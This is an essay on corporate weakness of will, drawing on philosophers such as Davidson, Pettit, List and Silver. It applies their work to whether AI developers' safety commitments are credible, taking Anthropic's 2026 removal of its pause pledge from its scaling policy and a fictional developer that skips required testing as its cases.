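# Weakness of Will in Companies and the Credibility of AI Developers' Safety Commitments

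## When a company acts against its stated values

Weakness of will is the failure, without good reason, to act on one's judgement or keep one's resolution. Philosophers have discussed it since Plato, almost always as a problem for individuals. But companies also publish values and then act against them. There is a smaller literature on whether a company can literally be weak-willed, or whether insincerity, a change of mind or competitive pressure better explains such cases. The answer matters for AI developers because they wrote many of their own safety rules and can rewrite them.

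In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that has no such commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company listed the safeguards it would keep whatever its rivals did. It also recommended stricter safeguards to the whole industry, but added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That sentence was still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July 2026. By its own account, the company changed the policy before any pause was due. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote of restructuring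 the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels.

### Scaling policies and the pressure against them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework, is such a developer's published account of the safeguards it will have in place as its models reach given capabilities. "Scaling" means making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The core rule of a scaling policy is that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place before releasing it or, in some cases, before training it further. The level of ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold.

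Anthropic's 2023 policy set out a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its models of that time at ASL-2. A model would move up to ASL-3 if Anthropic found that access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also move up if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding on half of a listed set of tasks.

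ASL-3 then required security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anthropic also promised not to release an ASL-3 model until experts had deliberately attacked it and found no risk of catastrophe. The pause would apply if a model gained the abilities before the safeguards were ready.

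Other developers followed, and by December 2025 twelve companies had a policy of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the evaluation organisation that introduced the idea. Nine of these policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

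Halting is expensive, and the people who would lose money, most obviously investors, have influence over the decision. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of a stock-market listing might cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because the directors' duty is to balance the two, they decide how much profit to give up for a delay.

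Competition also puts pressure on developers. In November 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the relation between the main developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it bad. Employees have a financial stake too. NPR put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 staff at an estimated $232 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) put the average employee's expected wealth at over $40 million. Staff who argued for a delay would be arguing against their own financial interests. Anthropic listed nine months after its February policy change, so public shareholders did not cause the change, but the company already had rivals and private backers at the time. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict in the February policy, writing that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

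### Akrasia

Akrasia, often translated as "incontinence" in Aristotle, is acting intentionally against what one judges, at that moment, to be best. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compared the incontinent person to a city that votes for the right decrees and "has excellent laws, but does not apply them". He compared the vicious person to a city that applies bad laws. While Aristotle used an organisation as an analogy for a person, Silver (2024) argues in *Corporate Weakness of Will* that those who hold companies morally responsible should accept that companies can literally be weak-willed.

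In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that akrasia is possible even in people, arguing that nobody knowingly does the worse thing. On his account, a pleasure close at hand looks bigger than it is, so a person who gives in to it has come to believe, for the moment, that giving in is best.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard modern definition in his 1970 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*. On his account, an agent is weak-willed when it does something intentionally while believing that an alternative is open to it and judging that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. A person who breaks a diet is therefore not weak-willed if they do it by accident, believe there is nothing else to eat, or have sincerely decided that the diet was a mistake. Davidson's conditions do not mention passion or inner struggle. Silver points out that people can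 act weakly while quite calm, which matters for applying the idea to companies, since a company presumably feels nothing.

### Judgements, resolutions, promises and commitment devices

Silver gives the example of Chip, who loves chocolate but thinks he has been eating too much of it lately. This is a judgement, a view about what is best. It does not bind him to anything, and he may revise it when he learns something new.

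Chip then decides not to eat chocolate at a party on Saturday, where he expects to find some. He now has a resolution, which is an intention formed in advance to withstand expected temptation. The philosopher Richard Holton holds that weakness of will is wrongly reconsidering a resolution. On this view, Chip can be weak even if the sight of the chocolate has changed his judgement by the time he eats it.

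Suppose Chip also tells his sister, who is giving up sweets, that he will go without on Saturday to keep her company. He has now made her a promise. He could drop the resolution on his own, but only she can release him from the promise, and she has grounds for complaint if he breaks it.

Finally, suppose Chip gives his sister fifty dollars to keep if he eats any. He is precommitting, which means acting now to make a later choice impossible or less attractive. The arrangement that binds him is called a commitment device, and in other cases it might be a contract, a law or a veto held by someone else. The fifty dollars give Chip a reason to abstain on Saturday even if by then he doesn't care about the resolution or his sister's feelings.

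A published safety policy can be a judgement, a resolution and something close to a promise at once. Anthropic's policy expressed a judgement about which abilities called for which safeguards. It was also a resolution, since the company hoped it would be an "internal forcing function" that made a growing staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. And it closely resembled a promise. Anthropic called it a public commitment in 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, singled out the pause as perhaps the most notable part.

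The policy was weaker as a commitment device. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that breaking a pledge would have hurt the company's reputation. But Anthropic kept the power to amend the text. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic board member contrasted the more flexible 2026 version with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the story behind that phrase, Ulysses stays tied up because his crew have orders to ignore him when he begs for release, whereas no one had orders to refuse Anthropic's changes to its own policy.

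### Four diagnoses

By the end of 2026, Anthropic had made a new commitment. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The credibility of this commitment depends partly on why the company dropped the earlier one.

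The company may have suffered from weakness of will. Silver illustrates the idea with an invented firm, Chairs 4 All, whose mission statement puts diversity in hiring and promotion among its highest priorities. Seven years later it has improved on no measure of diversity, and an audit finds it less diverse than 90% of firms of its size or in its sector. Biased managers may account for much of this, but Silver thinks the firm itself also failed, because it judged correctly what to do and could not enforce that judgment. The equivalent charge against Anthropic would be that it still thought its pause commitment right, or had made it for exactly this situation, and abandoned it when the sacrifice involved became clear. The timing gives the charge some support. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy updates that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the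 next threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Anyone who accepts this diagnosis can believe Amodei's new promise is sincere and still expect the company to break it when faced with a similar sacrifice, unless someone outside management has the power to enforce it.

A harsher reading is that the company never meant its pledge. While the commitment was still in force, a writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, complained in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that Anthropic had presented its policy misleadingly, because the text did not strictly require a pause and the writer did not expect one. Williams and Freund also thought a pause unlikely. They note that the policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards under stated conditions, and that the company nonetheless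 gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. This is evidence that Anthropic oversold the policy, but it doesn't show what anyone there intended in 2023, and the company did carry out a laborious part of the policy when it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. Silver concedes that weakness of will is especially hard to distinguish from a disingenuous resolution. If the pledge was empty, a firmer-sounding one is worth no more. It is cheap talk, meaning a statement the company can make and then break without losing anything, and outsiders learn something only from conduct that loses the company money or position.

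Anthropic says it revised the policy because of what it had learned. Its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, so the thresholds were weak grounds for persuading others to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked out of reach for any single company; the research institute RAND had described the highest standard of protection against theft by states as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. On Davidson's definition, someone who has sincerely changed their mind is not akratic. But as Socrates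 described, people close to a temptation find reasons for giving in and experience them as insight. If the revision was reasonable, it gives outsiders little reason to doubt the next commitment, which should last as long as the facts behind it do. They would then want to know which facts those are, and whether the company will say so when they change.

The remaining diagnosis is that the cause lies outside the company, in competition. Anthropic argued in the February policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make it safe. This overlaps with the claim that Anthropic changed its mind for good reasons, since competition is one of the reasons it gives. The two diagnoses differ over how much choice it had. In 2023 Anthropic had written that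 catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make such risk acceptable in its own, so it had at least foreseen the pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but also maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which would mean it had some choice. In a passage of that essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and called that very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A defender of the diagnosis can answer that a company with a lead of a few months could delay for six weeks without losing it, but could not pause indefinitely.

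If competition explains why a company acts against its stated values, the company's character predicts little, because a more scrupulous company in the same position would do much the same. Outsiders can still believe commitments that are easy to keep and those that depend on what rivals do. For example, Anthropic still undertakes to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors can show strong safeguards. For commitments that would put a company behind its rivals, outsiders would learn more from whether there is a law or an agreement among the developers than from the wording of the next policy.

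## Whether a company can hold a judgement of its own

An agent can act against its judgement only if it has one. Silver addresses his argument for corporate weakness of will to people who already accept that companies can judge and act, and sets aside their dispute with sceptics. Much of that dispute concerns the work of philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue in *Group agency* (2011) that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents, over and above the people who make them up.

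People talk as if companies had minds. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton held in the 1970s that such talk is metaphorical, and that saying a group believes something just means that all or most of its members do. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, replies with cases where we cannot mean this, because the group reaches a conclusion that every member rejects.

### The discursive dilemma

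Suppose the three directors of an AI company have to decide whether to delay a model. They agree that the company should delay if the risk is serious, a delay would reduce it and the cost is bearable, and should otherwise go ahead. They vote as follows.

| | Is the risk serious? | Would a delay reduce it? | Is the cost bearable? | Should we delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
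| Director B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

Each director is consistent. A worries about the risk but doesn't think waiting would help, B sees no serious risk, and C thinks the company can't afford to wait. So all three oppose a delay, although a majority accepts each reason for one. If the board votes only on whether to delay, it decides unanimously to go ahead with the model. But if the chair takes a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results, the board commits itself to a delay that no director favours.

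Pettit's own example has the same pattern of votes. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. Pettit was generalising a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed in courts with several judges. One majority may find that there was a valid contract and a different majority that the defendant's conduct was a breach, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. In a discursive dilemma, majority votes on the reasons for a decision support one answer, while the majority vote on the decision itself supports the opposite.

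A board could try to avoid the dilemma by never voting on reasons. Pettit replies that a group with a lasting purpose still builds up a record of judgements, which eventually bear on a new question. He imagines a political party that announces in March that it won't raise taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Even if each member's views are consistent, the majority votes can commit the party to three policies that are inconsistent with one another.

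A company with a scaling policy is in much the same position as the party. If it finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold and that the safeguards aren't ready, its earlier judgements commit it to holding the model back, even if every director would now vote to release it. The company could instead restore consistency by giving up one of those judgements, for instance by rewriting the policy. Pettit allows that a group may sometimes do this, but he thinks a group that always did it would lose credibility, because nobody could take "such a routinely inconstant entity" seriously.

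### The impossibility theorem

It is natural to hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule of a very broad kind can. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate claims and a further claim that connects them, such as "both are true". List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out four conditions on the rule, which in plain words are these:

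- The rule works whatever combination of views the members hold, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- The group's views come out complete and consistent too. "Complete" means that the group accepts either the claim or its denial on every question before it.
- The group's view on each claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and the rule works the same way for every claim.
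- Every member counts equally.

No rule meets all four, and the directors' votes on the risk and on the effect of a delay show why. A accepts only that the risk is serious, B accepts only that a delay would reduce it, and C accepts both. Consider three claims: that the risk is serious, that a delay would reduce it, and that these are not both true. Each claim has two of the three directors in favour, so a rule that counts directors equally and treats all claims alike must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the board contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the board denies that the risk is serious and denies that a delay would reduce it, yet holds that both are true. Any larger group with an odd number of members can divide with the same effect. A group with an even number can split equally over a single claim, and the rule must then accept both the claim and its denial,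 or neither.

So a group that wants to stay consistent has to give something up, such as the ability to cope with every possible disagreement. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox disappears if, roughly, the members can stand in a line so that, on every claim, those in favour are on one side and those against are on the other. The majority view is then always the view of the person in the middle, who is consistent. The three directors can't form such a line, because each is alone in rejecting one of the reasons for delay and would therefore have to stand at one of its two ends.

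The group could also leave some questions undecided by requiring more than a simple majority. For the directors' four questions, any threshold above three quarters would keep the board's judgements consistent. A consistent director must reject at least one of the three reasons or the decision to go ahead, so at least one of these four must have a quarter or more of the directors against it. On a board of three, though, a threshold above three quarters means unanimity. The board would agree not to delay but have no view on whether the risk was serious. Pettit sets unanimity aside because groups that insisted on it could not settle many pressing questions.

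Another way out is to stop counting members equally and let one person decide. This produces consistency for a trivial reason and weakens the argument for a group mind. Pettit (2023) acknowledges in *Five elements of group agency* that we might then describe the result as one powerful individual whom others obey. If a founder settles every important question at an AI company, the company's judgement may just be the founder's.

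Pettit expects most groups to stop deciding each claim by the votes on that claim alone. Instead, they vote on the reasons and accept the conclusion that follows. *Why Change the Subject?* (Szigeti 2014) lists several drawbacks of this procedure. The choice of which claims count as reasons may be arbitrary, and whoever sets the agenda can manipulate the outcome. There may also be evidence against the conclusion, in which case the group would do better to rethink a premise. Pettit's recent work has a more flexible procedure, the straw vote. Members vote provisionally on each issue, check the result against their earlier votes, and discuss which vote to discard if they conflict. The directors might delay the model or release it, but either way the board's official view would differ from the view of most directors on at least one question.

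### Functionalism

Pettit relies on functionalism to argue that a board has a mind, because a gap between the board's official view and the directors' views does not prove that it has one. Functionalism is the theory that a state counts as a belief or an aim because of the role it plays, not the material it consists of. A belief is, roughly, a state that responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, and guides the agent towards what it wants. In Pettit's simplest example, a robot stands fallen bottles upright. It scans a table, registers where each bottle lies and adjusts its grip to the bottle's size and distance. On this account, the robot already has a goal and something like beliefs about the table.

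Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent in this sense. Strangers who form a human chain to save a drowning child share a plan, but there is no fact about what the group would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A corporation, by contrast, has standing procedures for working out what to do in new situations. On List and Pettit's test, as Moen (2023) summarises it, a group is an agent if we can best interpret its behaviour by viewing the group as an agent that forms attitudes and acts on them rationally. A company can pass this test without consulting all its staff on every question. Pettit thinks it is enough for most members to go along with the procedures, even if they do so unwillingly, for the wages.

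In his 2003 chapter, Pettit considers several reasons for denying that something which functions like a mind is one. One is that minds require inherently mental material, but brain tissue does not seem inherently mental either. Another is that the appearance of thought might be due to remote control, but a company forms its judgements inside its own organisation. A third is that nothing makes the group's states be about one thing and not another. Pettit answers that they get their content from the words in which members express them. He thinks a group's judgements depend entirely on its members, so an exact copy of the members, with their attitudes, relations and readiness to follow the procedures, would have all the same group judgements. The resulting agent has no perception or feeling of its own, and he describes it as "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic".

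Pettit nonetheless argues that such groups can be persons, because they can speak for themselves and others can hold them to what they say. An individual who reports an intention and fails to act on it can offer the excuse that they were wrong about their own mind, or that they have since changed it. In Pettit's view, a group cannot use the first excuse, because its authorised statement is what gives it the intention. It can also make a pledge, which rules out the second excuse too. Anthropic's main defence for dropping its commitment to pause is that it learned more and thought again. The company can use that defence if it only declared an intention in 2023, but much less easily if it made a pledge.

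### The case against corporate minds

Manuel Velasquez, John Hasnas, David Rönnegard and Kirk Ludwig, among the best-known sceptics, hold in different ways that only individuals have intentions and deserve blame. As Silver describes the sceptical position, it is "pure metaphor" to suggest that a firm can want or judge anything, and any blame we feel towards a firm is really meant for its employees, even when we don't know which ones. Another worry is practical. If the public is satisfied with the complaint that a company betrayed its values, which names nobody, the managers who made the decision can avoid blame, while the penalty may fall on shareholders and staff who had no part in it.

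Szigeti is a sceptic who accepts everything in the directors' table. He grants that a group may hold a view that no member holds, and that we can call its views rational or irrational, but he denies that the group reasons. He thinks groups become inconsistent because individually rational people can fail to think about how their views will combine, and those people, if anyone, are to blame. Suppose the board adopts the rule of deciding by reasons and so ends up with a delay. Three people chose the rule and cast the votes, and the same three could call for another vote tomorrow. Their reasons may concern the company's interests and not their own, but on Szigeti's view these are still reasons for individuals, so it is hard to see what a corporate mind would be left to do.

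Defenders reply that a company's judgements can outlast everyone who made them. Hernandez Flowerman, in *Weakness of Political Will*, points out that the US Supreme Court has changed its membership completely and is still the same court, with its own method of reaching decisions. A safety policy can likewise guide a company after its drafters have left. Defenders also hold that a firm can be responsible for a misdeed even when no individual in it is responsible to the same degree. Blaming the firm doesn't require excusing its managers. These replies work well against Quinton, who held that a group's belief was just the sum of its members' beliefs. They are weaker against Szigeti, who can say that a policy lasts because each new set of managers chooses to keep it.

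A narrower objection, from the philosopher K. Brad Wray, is that groups accept claims without believing them. To accept a claim is to adopt it as a basis for action, which one can do at will and for practical reasons, whereas belief depends on evidence and isn't voluntary. A board might accept that a risk is serious because its lawyers advise it to, even if every director privately doubts it. If weakness of will means acting against a belief about what is best, then on Wray's view a company can't be weak-willed. Silver is inclined to reply that groups do have beliefs, but he notes that one could also look more closely at what a judgement is, which seems more promising. List and Pettit's theorem models a judgement on an act of assent, which a board plainly can perform. A company that officially accepts that it should delay a model and then releases it has acted against what it accepted, whether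 or not we call that a belief.

### Doubts about Pettit's argument

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, is sympathetic to the idea of group minds but thinks Pettit's argument undermines itself. The argument depends on a difference between what the group intends and what its members intend. But if no director favours the delay, they presumably go along with it because each of them wants the company to follow its own procedures. Each director then has an intention that explains the delay, and we no longer need to suppose that the company has a mind of its own.

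Roth also doubts that a group as Pettit describes it intends anything. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday has settled the matter. If nothing has changed by Saturday and they still treat it as an open question, they probably never intended to go. Yet Pettit says that it is always up to the individual whether to act on the group's behalf. So after the board decides to delay a release, the manager in charge of it must still decide whether to comply, and the board has settled nothing. Predicting that the manager will comply is not enough either, because someone who intends a result tries another way to achieve it when it looks unlikely, rather than just revising a prediction.

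Roth's remedy is that members can act directly on the group's intention and treat the question of what to do as closed. This describes most working life fairly well, since an engineer who hears that a launch is off doesn't usually deliberate about whether to launch anyway. It is less convincing at the top of a company, where the people who must carry out a safety policy may also be able to rewrite it, and so can reopen the question.

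Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how a group agent could come into existence. He imagines a television station asking three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two of them want it to replace one of the programmes, but a majority opposes dropping *Game of Thrones* and a majority opposes dropping *Mad Men*. Nobody would call the viewers irrational, because they are three people who disagree. Calling a court or a board irrational for the same pattern of votes seems to assume that it is already a single agent with a duty to be consistent.

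Pettit can answer that the directors, unlike the viewers, share a purpose, and that each of them can see this purpose will fail if the board's judgements conflict. Townsend accepts that this explains why the directors feel pressure to reason as one, but doubts that it explains how they manage to. If the group does the reasoning, it was already an agent. If the individuals do it, each would have to intend to become a working part of someone else's mind, and Townsend doesn't think anyone can intend this. He tentatively suggests that a group's standing as an agent depends partly on other people treating it as one. A company can meet this condition more easily than most groups, because courts, customers and regulators already treat it as a single party that must answer for what it has said.

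### What survives if the sceptics are right

If only individuals can judge and intend, no company is literally weak-willed, and Pettit's claim that groups can be akratic is false. Silver mentions a minimal version of weakness, on which even a firm with no mental states acts weakly if it has most reason to do something, is in a position to act on that reason and fails to. A sceptic about corporate minds could perhaps accept this version, but it requires so little that weakness would be hard to distinguish from malfunction.

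If a company cannot hold a judgement of its own, the charge that it lied about its values would become a charge against the people who wrote or approved the statement. The defence that it changed its mind for good reasons would have to be about its directors' and executives' reasons. Neither would be much harder to investigate, because the evidence already consists largely of what those people wrote and did.

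Even if companies have no minds of their own, competition could still explain their conduct, since rivals and investors would still put pressure on executives. Commitment devices do not depend on a corporate mind either, because they restrain individuals. A sceptic about corporate minds who was deciding whether to believe an AI developer's next promise would want to know who can change the policy and what those people would lose by changing it.

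## The view that companies can be weak-willed

Philosophers have written a great deal about akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, in individuals but very little about it in groups. Szanto (2017), in *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink*, found hardly any accounts of group akrasia and thought this surprising, since akrasia probably does more harm in groups than in individuals. Silver notes that defenders of corporate responsibility have concentrated on whether a company can be responsible at all, and few have asked what leads a company to do wrong.

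Suppose the board of Acme AI, a fictional developer, requires six weeks of internal testing for dangerous abilities before any model goes on sale. The board publishes the rule but changes nothing else. Acme's launch calendar still allows two weeks for testing, managers earn a bonus for launching on time, and engineers pass a model to the testers only after finishing everything else. A year later, Acme has launched four models, none with six weeks of testing. The accounts of corporate weakness differ over where Acme went wrong.

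### Members who disagree with the rule

Pettit defines akrasia broadly in *Akrasia, collective and individual*. An agent is akratic if its own beliefs, intentions or other attitudes require it to do something, the conditions for doing it are favourable, and it still doesn't do it. Conditions are unfavourable if, for example, the agent has a compulsion it can't get rid of, or faces a threat or temptation so strong that it is mesmerising. Pettit accepts that his definition may not match what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will.

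Pettit argues that a mere collection of people cannot be akratic, and his work on group minds suggests why. He points out that if polls find that the public's views on taxes and spending conflict, nobody can fairly criticise the public, because it never undertook to make its views consistent. A company has undertaken to do so, which makes akrasia possible. As the discursive dilemma shows, a company that reasons consistently can commit itself to something most of its members oppose, and it then relies on those members to carry it out.

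Pettit leaves it to each member whether to do so. He rejects the idea that the company is a second person inside the employee's head, who debates with the first about what to do. One of his objections is that two people whose reasons conflict sometimes have to compete or toss a coin, and we can't imagine that happening within one head.

Suppose Acme's board arrived at the testing rule by voting on the reasons for it, and most of the directors and staff privately think six weeks is excessive. The head of releases has a new model that is less capable than one already on sale and corrects an error that hospitals have complained about. She believes that waiting would harm patients and prevent nothing, so she launches it after two weeks. By doing what she thinks is right, she has made Acme act against its own judgement. Pettit, quoted by Silver, writes that virtue in the members "may make for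 akrasia in the group as a whole".

Pettit takes his general picture from Plato, who compared the soul to a city with a constitution. When a person or a company presents itself as a single agent, it claims a kind of unity, and akrasia is a failure to achieve that unity. A company can fail in this way even when its leaders are firm. Acme's staff did not act as parts of one agent, though its directors may have been quite determined.

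Silver doubts that much corporate weakness resembles Pettit's example. The people in that example have a say in the group's decisions, know what the group should do, and defy it for reasons of their own. Most employees of a large company have no say in board policy, may be only dimly aware of what it requires, and think of themselves as doing the company's business. Silver also doubts that Pettit's case is really weakness. If the staff follow their own motives, the company may be failing to respond to its reasons, much as a person with a compulsion does, and many philosophers distinguish compulsion from weakness. The comparison is a little unfair to Pettit, whose definition already excludes compulsions that the agent can't get rid of. But it is still unclear whether the early launch was Acme's own act or one that its head of releases imposed on it.

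### Companies built to override weakness

Peter French, who began arguing in the 1970s that companies can be morally responsible, thought they should be less prone to weakness than people are. On his account, a company acts when its employees act in the roles set by its decision structure. Silver quotes a 1995 passage in which French wrote that these structures can be "specifically built to override human weakness of will". Chip, the man who can't resist chocolate at parties, can't redesign his appetite, but Acme could set its publishing software to block any model without six weeks of test records. The head of releases then couldn't launch early, whether she wanted to help hospitals or to collect her bonus.

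Silver thinks companies could perhaps be like this but mostly aren't. They don't always follow their rules and procedures, though these are so prominent in corporate life that it is easy to assume they do. His example is a stylised version of the Volkswagen scandal, with fuel-efficiency tests in place of the emissions tests on which the real company cheated. In his version, Volkswagen wants to make cars cheaply and doesn't care about the environment. It knows that the law sets a fuel-efficiency standard, so it adopts a policy of meeting the standard, even if cheating on the tests would be easier. It then cheats on the tests, and has to pay heavy fines and apologise. Silver thinks it unreasonable to suppose that Volkswagen didn't appreciate its reasons for obeying the law. In his view, it couldn't turn its judgement into action, and its many rules restrained it no better than private principles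 restrain individuals.

The example shows that a company with many rules can break them. It is weaker evidence that the real Volkswagen was weak-willed, because Silver stipulates that the policy came first and was genuine, and a suspicious outsider would dispute that. He also grants that the greed and akrasia of individual managers may explain the fraud, and a sceptic about corporate minds would say that no further explanation is needed.

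French's proposal is also limited because a company that could override its employees' weakness might still be weak itself, since the head of releases in Pettit's version of the story showed no weakness. Silver adds that individual weakness is too personal for an employer to eliminate by design. For example, someone who believes they ought to resign but keeps coming in and working hard is weak-willed in a way that benefits the company.

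### Weakness without feelings

Chip feels the pull of the chocolate when he gives in, and regret afterwards. Most defenders of corporate responsibility deny that companies feel anything, so it might seem that companies can't give in to temptation. Silver replies by collecting six explanations that philosophers have offered for lapses like Chip's and asking what each one requires. All six have at least a rough equivalent at Acme.

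| Explanation | Chip at the party | Acme before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion | The chocolate looks better close up than it is | Forecasts shown to the board exaggerate the gains from launching now |
| Corruption of the will | His will gives way | The controls that should hold back a launch give way |
| Overwhelming desire | He wants the chocolate more than he wants to do what is best | The aim of earning revenue outweighs the rule |
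| Insufficient desire | His judgement that he should abstain hardly moves him | Nobody's pay or promotion depends on testing |
| Reconsidering a resolution | He reopens the question when he sees the chocolate | Managers reopen the question of six weeks whenever a launch is near |
| Habit | He eats what is in front of him without thinking | Engineers send models for testing two weeks before launch, as they always have |

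Corruption of the will is the hardest of these to apply to a company, because exerting one's will seems to involve a feeling of effort. But Silver notes that few recent philosophers believe in a separate faculty called the will that temptation could corrupt. Those who write about willpower usually mean something more ordinary, such as the effort of not reopening a question. A company may make no such effort, but it has other means of self-control, and these can fail.

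Chip's weakness also doesn't depend on a strong feeling, although "overwhelming desire" suggests one. If the desire literally overwhelmed him, he would be acting under compulsion. He is weak-willed because he acted on the desire instead of his better judgement. Silver thinks the same could happen if Chip merely reflected on his incentives with a bias towards rewards that come soon. Companies have incentives, and a company that reviews its results every quarter can easily have this bias.

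Aristotle explains weakness of will by insufficient desire, and a company can easily fit this explanation. It reaches a judgement, but nothing in the organisation moves anyone to act on it. Silver suggests that this is also the best way to understand Pettit's cases. On illusion, he argues that perception need not be conscious, and that a firm can present an opportunity to its managers so misleadingly that they wrongly abandon a resolution.

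Guilt and regret are less of an obstacle than they seem, since a company can apologise without feeling anything, and some philosophers deny that even people must feel regret when they are weak-willed. Ordinary usage may also support Silver's view. The five experiments in *Non-psychological weakness of will* suggest that, contrary to what philosophers had assumed, people don't judge whether someone is weak-willed purely by that person's state of mind. This doesn't imply that they would call a company weak-willed.

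### Habit

Of the six explanations, Silver thinks habit accounts for most corporate weakness. Executives decide on a new direction, but everyone else keeps working as before. Because a company's conduct consists of what its employees do, the company tends to keep acting as it always has, and this is harder to avoid in larger, more complex companies. At Chairs 4 All, Silver's invented firm with the diversity statement, the executives did too little to change how managers hired people. The managers who followed the old routine were not rebelling, because they were still acting for the company's original reasons for setting it up.

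Acme's year looks much the same. The engineers hand over the model in the last fortnight, the testers run whatever tests fit into the time, and a manager signs the form because managers have always signed it. They break the testing rule without anyone deciding to, because they are all still following a policy of launching on time that was once sensible. Anthropic seems to have expected this difficulty in 2023, when it hoped its scaling policy would be a "forcing function" on its own staff.

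Management researchers have studied organisational routines at length, but Silver cautions that a pattern in what employees do is not always a pattern in what the company does. If Acme's engineers always go to lunch at noon, it would be odd to call this one of Acme's habits. We can blame the company for keeping a routine only if the routine is part of how it makes and sells its models.

Silver also thinks companies are less likely than people to talk themselves out of a resolution. A person who gives up running on the first day, for example, might decide that running is bad for the knees anyway. Silver attributes this to our continuous train of thought and our need to seem rational to ourselves, which he doubts companies share. He doesn't expect the executives of Chairs 4 All to respond to the audit by saying that the firm behaved well and merely forgot to update its mission statement. Pettit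 attributes slightly more of an inner life to companies, arguing that members must think of a company's past statements as what "we" hold, or they would have no reason to adjust its other judgements to fit. But as Silver says, a spokesperson's use of "we" is very different from an inner conversation that shapes the company's reasoning as it happens.

This contrast between people and companies seems too sharp. Even if a company has no inner voice, it can rationalise quite well through meetings, strategy papers and staff whose job is to write justifications. In February 2026, Anthropic deliberately dropped its commitment to pause and published its reasons. Whether or not those reasons were good, the decision was not a habit. Silver's account of habit fits a developer like Acme, which keeps its policy but doesn't follow it, better than one that rewrites its policy.

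### Breaks between aims and action

Hernandez Flowerman's account covers both kinds of developer. She writes about governments, with American climate policy as her main example, but companies also meet her conditions for being a group agent. She objects that Pettit looks for akrasia only in the gap between a group and its members, when a group's own deliberation can also fail. She adapts a scheme by the philosopher Amélie Rorty to trace the steps from a group's basic aims to its actions, and finds four places where the process can fail.

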